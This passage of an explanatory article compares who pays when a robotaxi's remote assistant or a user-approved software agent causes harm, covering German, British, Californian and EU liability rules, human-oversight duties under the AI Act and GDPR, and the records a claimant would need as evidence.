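A newer state law addresses some of the problems San Francisco had during the power cut. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency services and a way to speak to a remote human operator through the car. When officials order an area cleared, the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. Police can also issue the company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. The notice creates a dated record that could help in a later claim, though it does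 not compensate anyone.

| | Who pays an injured person first | What the injured person must prove | The adviser's own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The holder or its insurer | That the vehicle's operation caused the harm | Liable in tort for negligence, with no presumption of fault |
| Britain | The insurer | That the automated vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | The insurer may seek repayment from a responsible person or firm |
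| California | Whoever the injured person successfully sues, unless there is a settlement | Negligence or a defective product, and that it caused the harm | Liable for negligence, though the employer normally pays |

This comparison has a gap at the federal level in the United States. The bill Senator Markey announced gives an injured person no rights unless Congress passes it. Without it, a claim over an assistant's mistake would depend mainly on state law.

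### Who pays for a software agent's mistake

An employer is normally liable for harm its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. If an employee carelessly approves a command that deletes a customer's records, the customer can claim against the employer. The employer may also be liable for its own decisions, such as giving an agent unnecessary access to records.

The agent cannot be a defendant, because the law does not treat it as a person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Nobody had approved the chatbot's answer, but a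 company that blamed an agent for an action a person had approved would face the same problem.

California has written a similar rule into law. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

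The last of these arguments matters for approval prompts. A developer cannot argue that its agent acted alone, but it can argue that the user approved the action. If the prompt hid the consequence, the user's lawyer can reply that the approval deserves little weight. The prompt experiments described earlier could support that reply because they show how often careful people miss problems in poorly designed prompts.

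A developer may also be liable for selling a defective product. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed. Even where software counts, American product law usually covers injury and damage to property rather than purely financial loss. A business that lost sales because an agent deleted its price list would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer, which may limit what it can recover.

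The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, as the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note. It replaces the old rules only for products that go on the market after that date. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Besides injury and property damage, the directive covers the loss of data, unless the person used the data for professional purposes. It could therefore help someone whose agent deleted family photographs, but not a firm that lost its accounts.

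The directive also treats approvals differently from California's law. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, but the injured person's own carelessness can. Suppose a defective agent destroys €10,000 worth of someone's personal data after another person carelessly approves the action. The data's owner can claim the whole €10,000 from the manufacturer. If the owner had approved the action and a court put 30% of the fault on them, they might recover only €7,000.

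It is less clear how the directive would treat a remote assistant. The directive covers digital services that the manufacturer controls and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A robotaxi that cannot get past an obstacle without advice seems to need such a service. But the directive does not cover services in general, and a company could argue that an assistant's judgement is human work rather than part of a digital product. Courts have not yet decided this.

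### When the law requires a human overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. As far as is appropriate to the risk, they must also be able to stop it safely with a stop button or similar control.

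Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. An employer that asked a junior recruiter to approve hundreds of an agent's decisions each hour would have trouble showing that the recruiter had enough support.

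The Act originally required most of these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. A person injured before the duties begin cannot claim that anyone breached them.

Many advised agents fall outside these two articles. An agent that sorts a private inbox is not normally high-risk. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe autonomous driving systems as high-risk, but Article 2 of the Act exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval rules from most of its direct requirements. Instead, the EU has to take the oversight requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

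European data-protection law has an older test of whether a human reviewer makes a real difference. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company cannot avoid the restriction just by having someone click "approve". Guidelines from European data-protection authorities require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

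The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber in April 2023. Uber had shut drivers out of its app after its systems flagged signs of fraud, and it argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had failed to show their role was much more than symbolic. It therefore treated the decisions as automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached them.

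This test is stricter than the policies that Green criticised, because it depends on what the reviewer could do and what they considered. For the reasons given earlier, a high approval rate would not show whether the reviews met the test, but a company that kept no record of what its reviewers looked at would struggle to defend their reviews. The test protects people only from certain decisions about them, so it would not help a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi.

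### A claim after a wrong answer

Suppose a robotaxi in California stops near a school bus and sends a remote assistant a query about whether the bus is loading pupils. The assistant, who works for a contractor, wrongly answers "No". The car drives past and breaks a pupil's leg. One company designed the car's software and runs the robotaxi service.

The pupil could sue the assistant for negligence, but the assistant probably could not pay much. The contractor is a better target because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. The pupil would have to prove that a reasonably careful assistant would have given a different answer, and that the car would then have stayed where it was. If the contractor is in another country, suing it in California and collecting any damages could also be difficult.

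Most claimants would therefore focus on the robotaxi company. They could claim that the company was itself negligent, for example because it chose an unsuitable contractor, gave assistants too little time or let the car act on a single answer. They could also claim that the driving system was defective, because it sent the assistant a confusing question or moved off while its sensors still detected a stop arm.

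The pupil could also argue that the company must answer for the contractor's mistake. A business is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but there are exceptions. If the company controlled how the assistants worked, a court might treat them as its own staff. Some duties are also too important to pass on to someone else. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), California's Supreme Court held a driver liable when her brakes failed because of a mechanic's negligent repair, even though she had not been careless. The pupil could argue that a company which puts driverless cars on the road likewise cannot pass on its duty to operate them safely. A court could reject the comparison because an assistant's answer, unlike brakes, is not part of the car.

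Whether the robotaxi company must answer for the contractor's fault could make a large difference to who pays. Suppose the pupil has $400,000 in medical and other financial losses, and a jury awards another $600,000 for pain and suffering. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the company and 30% on the contractor. In California, the pupil can collect all the financial losses from either of them, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. The company would therefore owe up to $820,000, and the pupil would have to get the other $180,000 from the contractor. If the company had to answer for the contractor's fault too, the pupil could collect the full $1 million from the company.

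The company and the contractor would want to explain the crash differently. The contractor would want to show that the car would have driven off whatever the assistant said. That would rule out the assistant's answer as a cause, but it would strengthen the claim that the car was defective. The company would want to show that the car was waiting properly and moved only because of the answer. If the company is liable for both the car and the contractor, the pupil may not need to know which explanation is right.

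The pupil could claim from the holder or its insurer in Germany, or from the insurer in Britain, without proving that the answer was careless. Companies would probably still have the same dispute with each other, but after the pupil had received the money.

### The records that would prove it

The pupil's lawyers would need much more than the word "No" to prove a claim in California. The table lists the main disputed facts and the records that would help establish them.

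| What someone has to prove | Useful records | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What the car asked and what the assistant answered | The exact wording of both messages, with times | Robotaxi company |
| What the assistant could see | The images as they appeared on the screen, including any delay or loss of quality | Robotaxi company, perhaps the contractor |
| Whether the assistant took reasonable care | How long the request was open, which views the assistant checked, and how many requests they had answered that shift | Contractor |
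| Whether the answer made the car move | The car's planned actions before and after the answer, its sensor data and its software version | Robotaxi company |
| Whether the company should have expected the mistake | Earlier wrong answers to similar questions, test results and complaints | Both |
| Whether the company controlled the contractor's staff | The contract, training materials, targets for answering quickly and disciplinary rules | Both |

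The car's camera images are not enough to show what the assistant saw. A recording stored in the car may be sharp even if the video that reached the assistant was small, blurred or delayed by a second. If the company kept only the sharp recording, the assistant might look careless for missing something that was never visible on their screen.

Whether the answer made the car move is the hardest question, because it depends on what the car would have done with a different answer. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the mistake. The company could replay the recorded scene with different answers, but the replay would be reliable evidence only if the company kept the software version that was running that day and let the pupil's experts check the test.

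German law requires the holder to store some of these records. The list in the Deutscher Bundestag bill includes the car's position and speed, its software version, network delays, when the supervisor released manoeuvres, and commands and information sent to the car from outside. The holder must store the data when the supervisor intervenes and after crashes and near misses. The list does not mention a copy of the supervisor's screen, so a company that kept every listed record might still be unable to show what the supervisor had seen.

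American claimants can ask a court to make the other side hand over relevant records. The companies that refused to give Senator Markey their figures might therefore have to disclose some of them in a lawsuit, though a judge may keep trade secrets from the public. The pupil's lawyers should write early to the company and the contractor, asking them to preserve their records before any are routinely deleted. A court can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep.

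The EU's new directive gives claimants similar help. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

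For a software agent, the equivalent records would be the user's instructions, the agent's steps, the exact prompt and the action that followed the approval. A log with only the time and the word "approved" would not be enough.
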